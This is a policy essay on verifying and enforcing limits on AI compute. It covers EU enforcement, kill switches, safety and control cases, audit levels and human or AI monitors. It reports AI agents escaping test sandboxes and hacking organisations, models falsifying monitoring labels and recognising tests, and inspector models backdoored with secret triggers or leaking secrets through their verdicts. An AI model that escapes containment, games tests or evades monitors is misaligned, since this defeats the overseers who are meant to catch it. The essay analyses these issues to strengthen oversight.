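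The European Commission usually starts by asking for documents. If it then wants to test the model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand as much access as the company's employees have, including the source code and the weights. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. Outside experts may do the testing, but the Commission has to consider their dealings with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

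*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw it from the market. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding.

A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The European Commission's *Article 101* then allows it to impose a fine of up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

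The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. This helps when the evidence is incomplete, because the Commission can punish obstruction without proving what the company was hiding.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only evidence that at first sight shows an infringement, and an urgent risk of serious damage. It makes sense to require less proof for a temporary order than for a fine, since the Commission can lift the order if the suspicion proves wrong.

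### The first test of those powers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. A testing partner had mistakenly given Claude access to the real internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

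The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called a meeting of the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October. The AI Office followed the panel's advice and asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about their security, external testing and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek reports that the Office sent each company two requests and received their replies by 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since.

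On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing, but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. A court may have to decide between these readings.

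The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, so nobody had to detect them, but formal proceedings will still start at least five months after OpenAI's disclosure. A monitor who suspected a forbidden training run could not wait that long. The power to issue emergency orders will therefore probably matter more than the size of the fine in enforcing a compute cap.

### Withholding chips and switching them off

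Governments that break a treaty need different sanctions. Scher and colleagues list export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, economic sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupting the dangerous project. Disruption could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing the data centre, which would risk a war.

Withholding chips is much less dangerous, and a few supplier countries can do it without entering the offender's territory. It works slowly because the chips already installed keep running, but it would have more effect in a fast-growing economy. Plan A lets compute grow up to fourfold a year. At that rate, if two countries began with equal compute and one received no more chips, it would have a quarter of the other's compute after a year and a sixteenth after two. Withholding chips depends on the offender being unable to make its own, and China is building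 an industry to make them.

Remote shutdown would be faster. Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours a version in which new American chips would need a code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If either government stopped sending codes, the other country's chips would stop working. If each site had its own codes, a government could in principle shut down one suspicious data centre instead of a whole industry.

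If the chips need a new code only once a month, a cheat could keep computing for weeks after the other side stopped sending codes, but if they need one every hour, a broken network connection could shut down an honest site. Governments would also worry about hackers forging or blocking the codes.

### Destroying the other side's data centres

Kokotajlo also suggests a cruder safeguard. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country's troops could seize the other's data centres. The staff would probably destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands, which would serve the same purpose. He thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

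The plan would destroy only the data centres built after the deal, returning both sides to roughly the compute they had at the start. Without this safeguard, the deal could make a later race more dangerous, because chips would have accumulated in the meantime. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is a year away from superintelligence when it signs in 2029. If the deal failed in 2033, the country might be only a month away.

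It isn't obvious why Canada or Mongolia would agree to this, but Kokotajlo expects some country to accept in return for money, a share of the data centres or a say in how AI develops. The host could then seize or destroy the chips too, so the two powers would have to negotiate over who else got that ability. Some people have told him that Washington would never build its data centres abroad, and others think politicians would never trust a technical kill switch, but he would try for both.

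### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, raised an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. If the United States destroyed China's new data centres, China would destroy America's in return, so China might cheat, believing that the United States would rather tolerate the cheating than ruin its own economy. The threat would also become less believable every year as the economy came to depend more on AI. If neither side carried out the threat, a race could begin with all the extra chips still running.

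Kokotajlo replied that the sacrifice is deliberate, because governments should be willing to make it only to stop something they fear even more. Otherwise, they would threaten each other's data centres over every tariff. They could handle smaller disputes with ordinary pressure, such as trade restrictions or exclusion from the Olympics.

His rule can be written as a simple condition. A government should destroy the compute only if:

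p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the rival's project causes a disaster that destroying the compute would prevent, H is the harm from that disaster, and C is the cost to the government of losing its own compute. If H is $100 trillion and C is $10 trillion, the government should act when p is above 10 percent. If the economy comes to depend on AI so heavily that C reaches $50 trillion, p has to exceed 50 percent.

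Kokotajlo accepts that the threat might fail. He imagines that a new American president favours AI, and that companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. The United States goes ahead despite the threat, and other governments, though worried, don't destroy the data centres because they think things will probably be fine. He argues that the world would still be better off than without a deal, because people would have had several more years to study the risk, and the remaining risk would be too low to justify destroying the compute.

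That last point is too reassuring. By the condition above, governments might accept a 40 percent risk of disaster because stopping the project had become so expensive, so their failure to act would not show that the project was safe.

A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario points to another difference from nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the warning that an AI project had become dangerous might come from a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. The critic also fears that governments would use the threat for other purposes, since a country whose economy depended less on AI than its rival's could gain an advantage by having both sides' data centres destroyed.

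Davidson would avoid much of this problem by restricting new data centres while allowing more progress in algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, companies would need time to build more compute, and nobody would have to destroy any. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable and says he would be happy with it. He still prefers Plan A because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because he thinks new kinds of AI system bring more risk than extra copies of familiar ones. Developers could also use the extra compute to run safer but less efficient designs.

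The choice between Plan A and Davidson's version depends partly on how credible one finds the threat to destroy the newer data centres. Plan A is easier to reverse if governments would carry out the threat, but if they wouldn't, Davidson's version leaves much less compute for a race.

### When the regulator approves something dangerous

None of these sanctions would help if the regulator had approved the dangerous work. Kokotajlo says his group's "number one concern" is that a company will persuade regulators that a new system is safe when it isn't. He thinks this is most likely early in the deal, before regulators and scientists have had time to learn. The group's second concern is that the deal will collapse.

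Plan A tries to reduce the risk by giving regulators more time and letting rival companies and academics challenge the evidence, but Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this removes it. He says anyone who is very afraid of such a mistake should support shutting down AI development instead. He thinks any plan that allows companies to build superintelligence has the same problem, and that most of the alternatives would leave regulators with less information or let the companies regulate themselves.

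More information helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on it. Plan A describes hypothetical failures in which the monitoring often works, but regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, or leaders underestimate a risk because they want their own project to succeed. The threat of losing compute can deter a government that knows it is cheating, but it does little to sway an official who sincerely believes a comforting explanation.

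The high rate of false alarms makes such explanations easier to believe. When 20 out of 21 alarms are false, "probably another faulty pump" is a sensible first guess, and an official who wants a project to continue can give that answer every time without lying. Monitors could require a second official, with no stake in the project, to review each closed case, and could publish the reasons for closing it.

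These rules would make it harder to dismiss a warning quietly, but a president could still read the warning, hear the objections and decide to go ahead.

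## What do human monitors contribute to a safety case or a control case?

A company that wants a regulator to approve an AI system has to explain why it thinks the system is safe. It can do this in a safety case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies the safety of a system. Monitors could use the same format to argue that a data centre has kept to a compute cap. The format's main advantage is that a sceptical reader can see which facts each conclusion depends on and check them.

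### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be false, such as that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe while a company's engineers use it to write code. Sub-claims explain why the main claim should be true, and each needs evidence. The company might argue that the system lacks the ability to cause one, and support this with test results. The argument also depends on assumptions it does not prove, such as that the system did its best in the tests.

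Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a much larger argument of this kind. The part on misalignment, which means that an AI system has aims its developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Claims 2 to 4 are that misalignment is unlikely or that the expected harm from it is low. No test can settle Claim 7, which is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

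In a control case, the company makes the more pessimistic assumption that the system may have harmful aims, and argues that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe anyway. Evidence that the system seems well-meaning therefore doesn't help. The company has to show that its safeguards would work against a system trying to defeat them. It also has to state how capable a system it is assuming, because safeguards that can contain a system that programs at a mediocre level may not contain one that programs very well.

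Claims 5 and 6 in Anthropic's report are control arguments. Claim 6 is only that the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had harmful aims that Anthropic didn't know about and that showed up across many situations, so most of the reassurance has to come from the other claims.

### Where people come in

Inspectors supply evidence for a safety or control case by confirming which models run on which machines. Much of the case may depend on this check, because if a company has tested one model but is running another, the test results don't apply to the model in use.

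In a control case, people can also be one of the safeguards. Suppose software raises an alert for 95 percent of dangerous actions, and a person reads 90 percent of those alerts in time and then makes the right decision 90 percent of the time. The safeguard works for about 77 percent of dangerous actions (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9), so quoting only the software's 95 percent in a control case would be misleading. The length of the delay also matters, because someone who opens an alert the next morning may be able to restore a deleted file but can't recall a stolen model. The person also needs the authority to stop the system without first persuading a manager who wants it to keep running.

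Reviewers examine the argument itself. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor checks one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a company trains one model at two sites, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP at each. Inspectors could correctly report that neither site had exceeded the cap, although the company had. A reviewer would have to notice that the findings about each site did not show that the company had complied.

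Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state what their findings depend on, and to treat the findings as out of date when those conditions change. For example, a chip count is no longer good evidence once the owner has installed another hundred servers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it.

### A small case about one site

Suppose monitors want to show that no training run above 10^24 FLOP took place last month at a declared site with 10,000 H100s. The site could do about ten times that much computing in a month, so they can't rely on its size. They might build the case from three checks:

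| Sub-claim | Evidence | An assumption behind it | Chance of missing a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site holds only the declared chips | Inspectors' chip count | The site plan shows every room | 10% |
| The chips did no forbidden training | Workload checks | The records cover every chip | 20% |
| No employee knows of a forbidden run | Interviews and confidential reports | Staff can speak safely | 30% |

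The percentages are invented, because nobody has measured these rates against an owner who is trying to cheat. The nearest published figure is for workload checks, where Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using readings such as power draw and network traffic. But the operators of those data centres cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate disguise. Even this imperfect case would be much stronger than what current rules provide. According to Ansari, governments in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers to report their own compute figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

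Now suppose the owner brought in extra chips and connected them to the declared ones for a forbidden run. Any of the three checks might expose this. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent

This multiplication applies only to a violation that every check could catch. If the owner did the whole run on declared chips, the chip count would be correct and would not reveal the violation. The workload checks and the staff reports would then both miss the run 6 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.3), ten times as often as when all three checks could catch it.

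The chance that a site with clean results has cheated depends partly on how likely cheating seemed before the checks, so it is not simply 0.6 percent. If monitors initially put the chance of cheating at one in ten, and honest sites always pass, clean results on all three checks would reduce it to about one in 1,500.

### When one cause defeats every check

The three checks may be less independent than they look, because they all rely on the owner's site plan. Inspectors count chips in the rooms on the plan, the workload checks cover the cables on it, and interviewers choose from the staff who work in those rooms. If the plan leaves out a hall, all three checks can miss it.

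Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of some such common cause. The chance that every check misses the violation becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0557, or about 5.6 percent

That is more than nine times the original figure. Clean results would now reduce a one-in-ten suspicion only to about one in 160. Better versions of the same checks would hardly help:

| Change to the case | Chance that every check misses |
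|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Halve the miss rate of all three checks | 5.1% |
| Halve the chance of a common cause | 3.1% |
| Add a fourth check that misses half of violations but doesn't share the common cause | 2.8% |

Adding a poor check that fails for different reasons, such as a reading from the electricity company's own meter or a conversation with a contractor the owner didn't choose, therefore helps more here than doubling the quality of the three good checks. This is a good argument for keeping people in the case even if instruments become far more accurate, because a witness who is often wrong can still be useful if the instruments are wrong at other times. But people's errors aren't automatically independent of the instruments' errors, and an inspector who follows the owner's map adds little protection against that map being false.

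The common cause makes all three checks give the same wrong answer, so comparing their results can't reveal it. Somebody has to trace each piece of evidence to its source and notice when two pieces lead to the same document, supplier or supervisor.

Anthropic's report has the same problem. Its Claim 3 is that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but the four sub-claims are weaker: "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately flawed training, "somewhat unlikely" based on how Anthropic trained the current models, and "unlikely" based on tests of the finished models. Four moderate reasons can reasonably support a strong conclusion if they would fail independently. But the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That could have made both the earlier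 and current models look better than they were, so at least two of the four reasons may share a weakness.

### An outside review of Anthropic's case

In October 2026 Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a non-profit evaluator, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assesses Anthropic's argument about misalignment. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. They used only the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. For an earlier pilot, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also received written answers and interviewed staff. Anthropic could veto the October review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

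The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

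The outside reviewers did not rely on the safeguards because some of the examples that Anthropic had withheld made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. A control case depends heavily on monitoring, so someone who read only the public version, however carefully, would have judged the case too favourably.

A safety conclusion that rests on AI systems' limited abilities won't last long. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In Plan A's world, where AI systems match top experts, reviewers could not argue from limited abilities. They would have to rely on the evidence about the systems' aims or on the safeguards, the parts of the case that METR found weak.

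METR had much more evidence in November. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its researchers had access to internal company data for about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see what was left out, but they have to trust METR's account of it. Even the reviewers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

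METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. So a reviewer with no power to block a model can still get a company to fix its argument.

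Whether METR is independent enough is disputed. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay also points out that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not made it timid. The ties could still make it miss the same things as the company, because people who talk every day tend to share assumptions. The objection that METR depends on Anthropic for access is harder to answer.

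### Four levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" can describe anything from reading one document to months of work with internal data. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. Their dates for the upper two levels assume that large investments begin soon, and their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | What the auditors get | What they could still miss | Expected to be feasible | Cost |
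|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system, with some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already in January 2026 | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of access to several systems, sample logs, compute records and staff | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Sabotaged monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
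| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records, several separate teams and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at AAL-1 mostly rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they gather their own evidence and repeat some of the company's tests, which should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but they still assume that nobody is deliberately deceiving them. Auditors try to detect deception by the company only at the two upper levels.

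METR's October review would not reach even AAL-1, because the reviewers did not test any models. Its November assessment looks closer to AAL-2 in time and access, but it covered the speed of research rather than the company's overall safety. AAL-1 is therefore clearly feasible now, and AAL-2 seems within reach for a company that cooperates. Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. The network taps that could supply some of AAL-4's tamper-evident records are still prototypes, so late 2027 looks optimistic.

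The small case about one site needs assurance levels that don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a finding at AAL-3, in which compute accounting confirms that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. That finding might satisfy a government checking its own companies, but they say a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes were very high. They expect that monitors may need AAL-4 for an agreement between the United States and China.

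Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could bring them closer to AAL-3. Anthropic's first choice is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two firms have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Neither the direct payment nor the partnership fits AAL-3 well, because Brundage and colleagues require somebody other than the audited company to pay and set strict rules on financial ties. A group of evaluators has also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

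AAL-4 goes further and requires verification by several teams with no shared dependencies, to prevent a single cause from making them all fail. An American team and a Chinese team would be less likely to share friends, employers or loyalties than two firms from San Francisco. But if both teams relied on signatures from the same Nvidia chips, one flaw in those chips could mislead them both, so AAL-4 auditors would also disassemble samples of the hardware.

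## Could AI systems do the monitoring instead of people?

Most of the people who check compute limits would spend their time reading inventories, job records, code, alerts and the safety arguments built on them. AI systems already read much faster than people, and in Plan A's world they would also understand the material as well as the best human experts. Keeping people in the job would then need a justification other than speed or understanding.

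### The case for an AI inspector

Reading all the research that one of Plan A's training sites could publish would take 120,000 people, or enough copies of an AI model. People are also slow compared with the AI systems they would be monitoring. In his interview for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagined expert-level AI systems that think 100 times as fast as humans. If a person takes ten minutes to deal with an alert, such a system has the equivalent of nearly 17 hours to finish what it was doing and hide the traces.

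An AI inspector might also keep secrets better than a person would, because, as Harack points out, engineers can verifiably wipe a computer's memory but not a person's. He describes how people could still examine secret evidence. They would work in a neutral facility, see only what the owner had agreed to show them, and send out one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. Afterwards, the rules might bar them from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack thinks is unworkable except perhaps to save an important agreement.

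Baker and colleagues compare human and AI auditors with fixed software tests. A fixed test can't follow up on an odd result. A human auditor can do so by designing a new test, but may leave the facility knowing whatever the first test revealed. An AI agent could follow up inside the facility, and the owner could then have the agent's memory erased.

The owner should insist on erasing the AI monitor's entire memory, not just single exchanges. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed single exchanges from the memory of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The model then revealed fewer of the deleted answers than when he simply told it to forget them. But an attacker could still tell the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange, because an exchange can influence what the model stores afterwards. Using a fresh copy of the model for each inspection would avoid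 this.

The inspector's verdicts could also leak secrets. At one bit per item and a million items a day, they come to 125,000 bytes a day, or about 40 pages of text. A rival could train its inspector to encode a stolen algorithm in the pattern of passes and failures. Giving a single pass or fail for the whole day would cut the leak to one bit a day, but after a failure investigators would not know which item to examine.

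### How well people keep watch

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch for brief, occasional signals over long periods, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then, including a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Across these conditions, observers' ability to tell signals from other events fell by an average of 0.71 standard deviations between the start and end of a watch, a medium to large effect by the usual conventions.

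The decline depends on the task. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, participants had to respond to every item in a stream except one rare kind. In a demanding version, they correctly held back on 59 percent of the rare items in the first of four blocks and 50 percent in the last. In an easier version, the rate stayed at about 65 percent throughout. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* adds that some experiments find no decline, and that tasks can be too easy as well as too hard.

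Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause remains in dispute. Observers may get worse at seeing the signal, become more reluctant to report it, or stop looking for a few seconds at a time. In one explanation that Klein and Feltmate discuss, observers may start out expecting too many signals and then adjust their reports to the number that actually appear. Some of the classic experiments had about 30 signals an hour, whereas a monitor at an honest site might wait years for a real violation. If this explanation is right, that monitor would end up reporting almost nothing, which is worrying for a treaty.

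Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes helped a great deal. Most of these studies used flashes, tones and digits, which are duller than an investigation, so the evidence counts against having people watch meter readings all day, but much less against inspectors who walk round a building or question its staff.

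### When people check a machine's advice

If software monitors the meters, people have to decide whether to trust its readings. Researchers call relying too much on automated advice "automation bias". *Trusting the Tool (2026)* distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem because the software did not flag it.

Most of the good experiments come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, so that the system would seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound advice, while the other's, according to a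 newsletter by Patel, contained serious errors in three of the six cases. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells, with help from a simulated AI that gave wrong advice about one particular mix.

| People | Accuracy with good advice or none | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
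| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Doctors with AI training | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
| Volunteers classifying cells | 96% (no advice) | 65% |

The drop among the radiologists is striking, but the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The doctors' figures compare bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap comes from good advice helping the doctors who received it.

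The experiment with cells also tested the effect of warning volunteers about AI errors. When the AI's advice was wrong, warned volunteers still misclassified 32 percent of samples, compared with 35 percent for those who were not warned. After the researchers took the AI away, the error rate on these samples was 24 percent for volunteers who had used it without a warning, 15 percent for those who had been warned, and 6 percent for those who had never used it. People who check an AI monitor's work for years might similarly absorb its mistakes and become poor judges of it.

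People can also trust machines too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, and contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI.

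Effort seems to explain part of the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check, and explanations from the AI don't reliably help. Treaty monitors would often face answers that are very hard to check, such as a finding that a million lines of code contain no forbidden training method, so I expect they would behave more like the radiologists than the cadets.

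### How well AI systems judge research

Monitors also have to judge what a piece of research is for, and AI systems have done poorly on the closest available test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. Random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent on that many pairs, so even the best result is hard to tell from chance. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

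The human figure also needs care, because it depends on which scores are counted. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Their estimated agreement was only 53 percent before the discussion. It rose to 68 percent for preferences that researchers held strongly after the discussion, and to 77 percent when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Some early disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal. A treaty body that asked a single expert, human or AI, for a quick verdict on an experiment would get an unreliable answer.

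A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The criticism is fair, and choosing the more promising of two proposals is also a different task from recognising a forbidden one. Clear rules would make the monitor's task easier, but Plan A's regulators would have to decide whether a new kind of learning was too dangerous to allow, which no checklist will settle.

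AI reviewers can rely too much on automated evidence, just as people do. *Trusting the Tool* reports that AI models searching code for security flaws defer unevenly to evidence from conventional scanning software. An owner who could tamper with the scanner might therefore mislead an AI auditor without altering the auditor itself.

### Whose model would it be?

Plan A assumes AI systems that match top experts, and such systems would presumably do much better on these tests. China and the United States would each still have reason to reject an inspector model trained in the other country, because its developer could have taught it to overlook certain violations.

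A hash can prove that both sides are running the same model, but not how the model will behave. The United Nations brief concludes that current techniques for examining the inner workings of frontier models are not good enough to reliably verify a model to another party, so negotiators would have to judge it by its behaviour. If the model caught all of 3,000 planted violations, they could be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than one in 1,000 violations of the same kind.

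A saboteur could easily defeat that test by training the model to misbehave only when it sees a secret signal. If the signal is a 64-bit string, testers who guess at random will almost never find it among the about 18 billion billion possibilities. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

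Rivals could instead build the inspector together. Harack notes that American and Soviet technicians jointly developed equipment for nuclear verification. He suggests that rivals could do the same for AI, or publish the designs and pay rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. To build an inspector model together, both sides would have to agree on the training data, watch the training and re-run parts of it. These checks could show that neither side had secretly altered the model, but training might still have given it aims that nobody intended.

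*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that an AI evaluator both sides trust would be one of the most useful tools a treaty could have, because it could check complicated properties without revealing anything else. It says this depends on favourable progress in AI. If that progress came, and each government could confirm it for itself, distrust of the evaluator would no longer be a reason to keep human monitors.

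Human inspectors don't pass this test either, since no government can examine the mind of an inspector from the other side. Governments accept inspections because each can send people it has chosen, and they could do the same with models.

### Two models on the same evidence

In this design, an American model and a Chinese model check the same records inside the isolated facility, and if either flags a problem, people review the case. An owner gains nothing by corrupting its own country's model, because the other model can still flag a violation. Neither government has to trust the other's model, but the owner still has to make sure that the rival country's model can't leak the records.

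It is hard to decide what to do when AI monitors disagree. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) compared how three models from different companies applied the same definition to the same chatbot answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 48.8 percent of the answers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.8 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 26.2 percent. The researchers had predicted that every pair of models would agree on at least 85 percent of answers, but GPT and Claude agreed on only 77 percent.

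Most of the disagreement between GPT and Claude comes from GPT's stricter threshold for flagging answers. GPT flagged 22.6 percentage points more answers than Claude, and the two disagreed on about 23 percent, so in almost every disagreement GPT had flagged an answer that Claude had passed. Two governments could narrow such a gap by working through examples in advance and adjusting their models until their thresholds matched.

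If the two governments' models disagreed on 1 percent of a million checks a day, people would have 10,000 disputes a day to review. A third model or a deeper technical test would have to resolve most of them first. Each government would also be tempted to make its model stricter with the other side's data centres than with its own, so both governments would need to see how each model scored the same practice cases.

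### Faults that the monitor shares

Adding a second AI monitor helps only if it fails in different ways from the first. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on "activation oracles", AI models trained to interpret the internal signals of other models. The researchers gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own. A further 20 models with secret words produced the same pattern.

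An AI monitor built from the model it watches could share that model's faults and therefore miss them. Plan A proposes that independently trained AI systems monitor one another, while teams of people and software keep trying to defeat them. But models from rival companies are trained on much of the same public text, and sometimes on one another's answers, so they may still share some faults.

The fault might also be a willingness to help other AI systems escape control. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of misbehaviour by frontier models from several developers, including models that falsified labels used for AI monitoring. But Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage when they tested four older models as coding assistants inside an AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Neither result shows how a much more capable monitor would behave over years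 of real work.

Few human faults come from a model's training data, so people are useful as a different kind of check, provided they have not spent years learning to make the same judgements as the model, as the volunteers in the cell experiment began to do.

This reason would no longer apply if governments could show that a monitor didn't share the faults of the systems it watched. They could start by exchanging sealed tests, in which each side secretly builds models with known flaws, hands them over and counts how many of the flaws the other side's monitor finds. These tests only cover flaws that somebody has thought to plant. For other flaws, the parties would be relying on the monitor having a different origin from the system it watches.

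### Somebody to hold responsible

A company found to have broken the law faces consequences and can ask who made the finding. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission decides, and a court can review its decision. Legislators can make an official resign, and a court can jail an inspector who takes bribes. Neither penalty can be applied to a model, although they can punish the people who chose it or lied about its tests.

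Better AI would not remove this reason, which doesn't depend on people being more accurate, but legislators could. A speed camera already produces evidence for a fine without an officer at the roadside, and the authority that runs it is responsible for the camera's errors. A regulator could treat an automated finding of a missing compute permit in the same way, with a right of appeal to a person.

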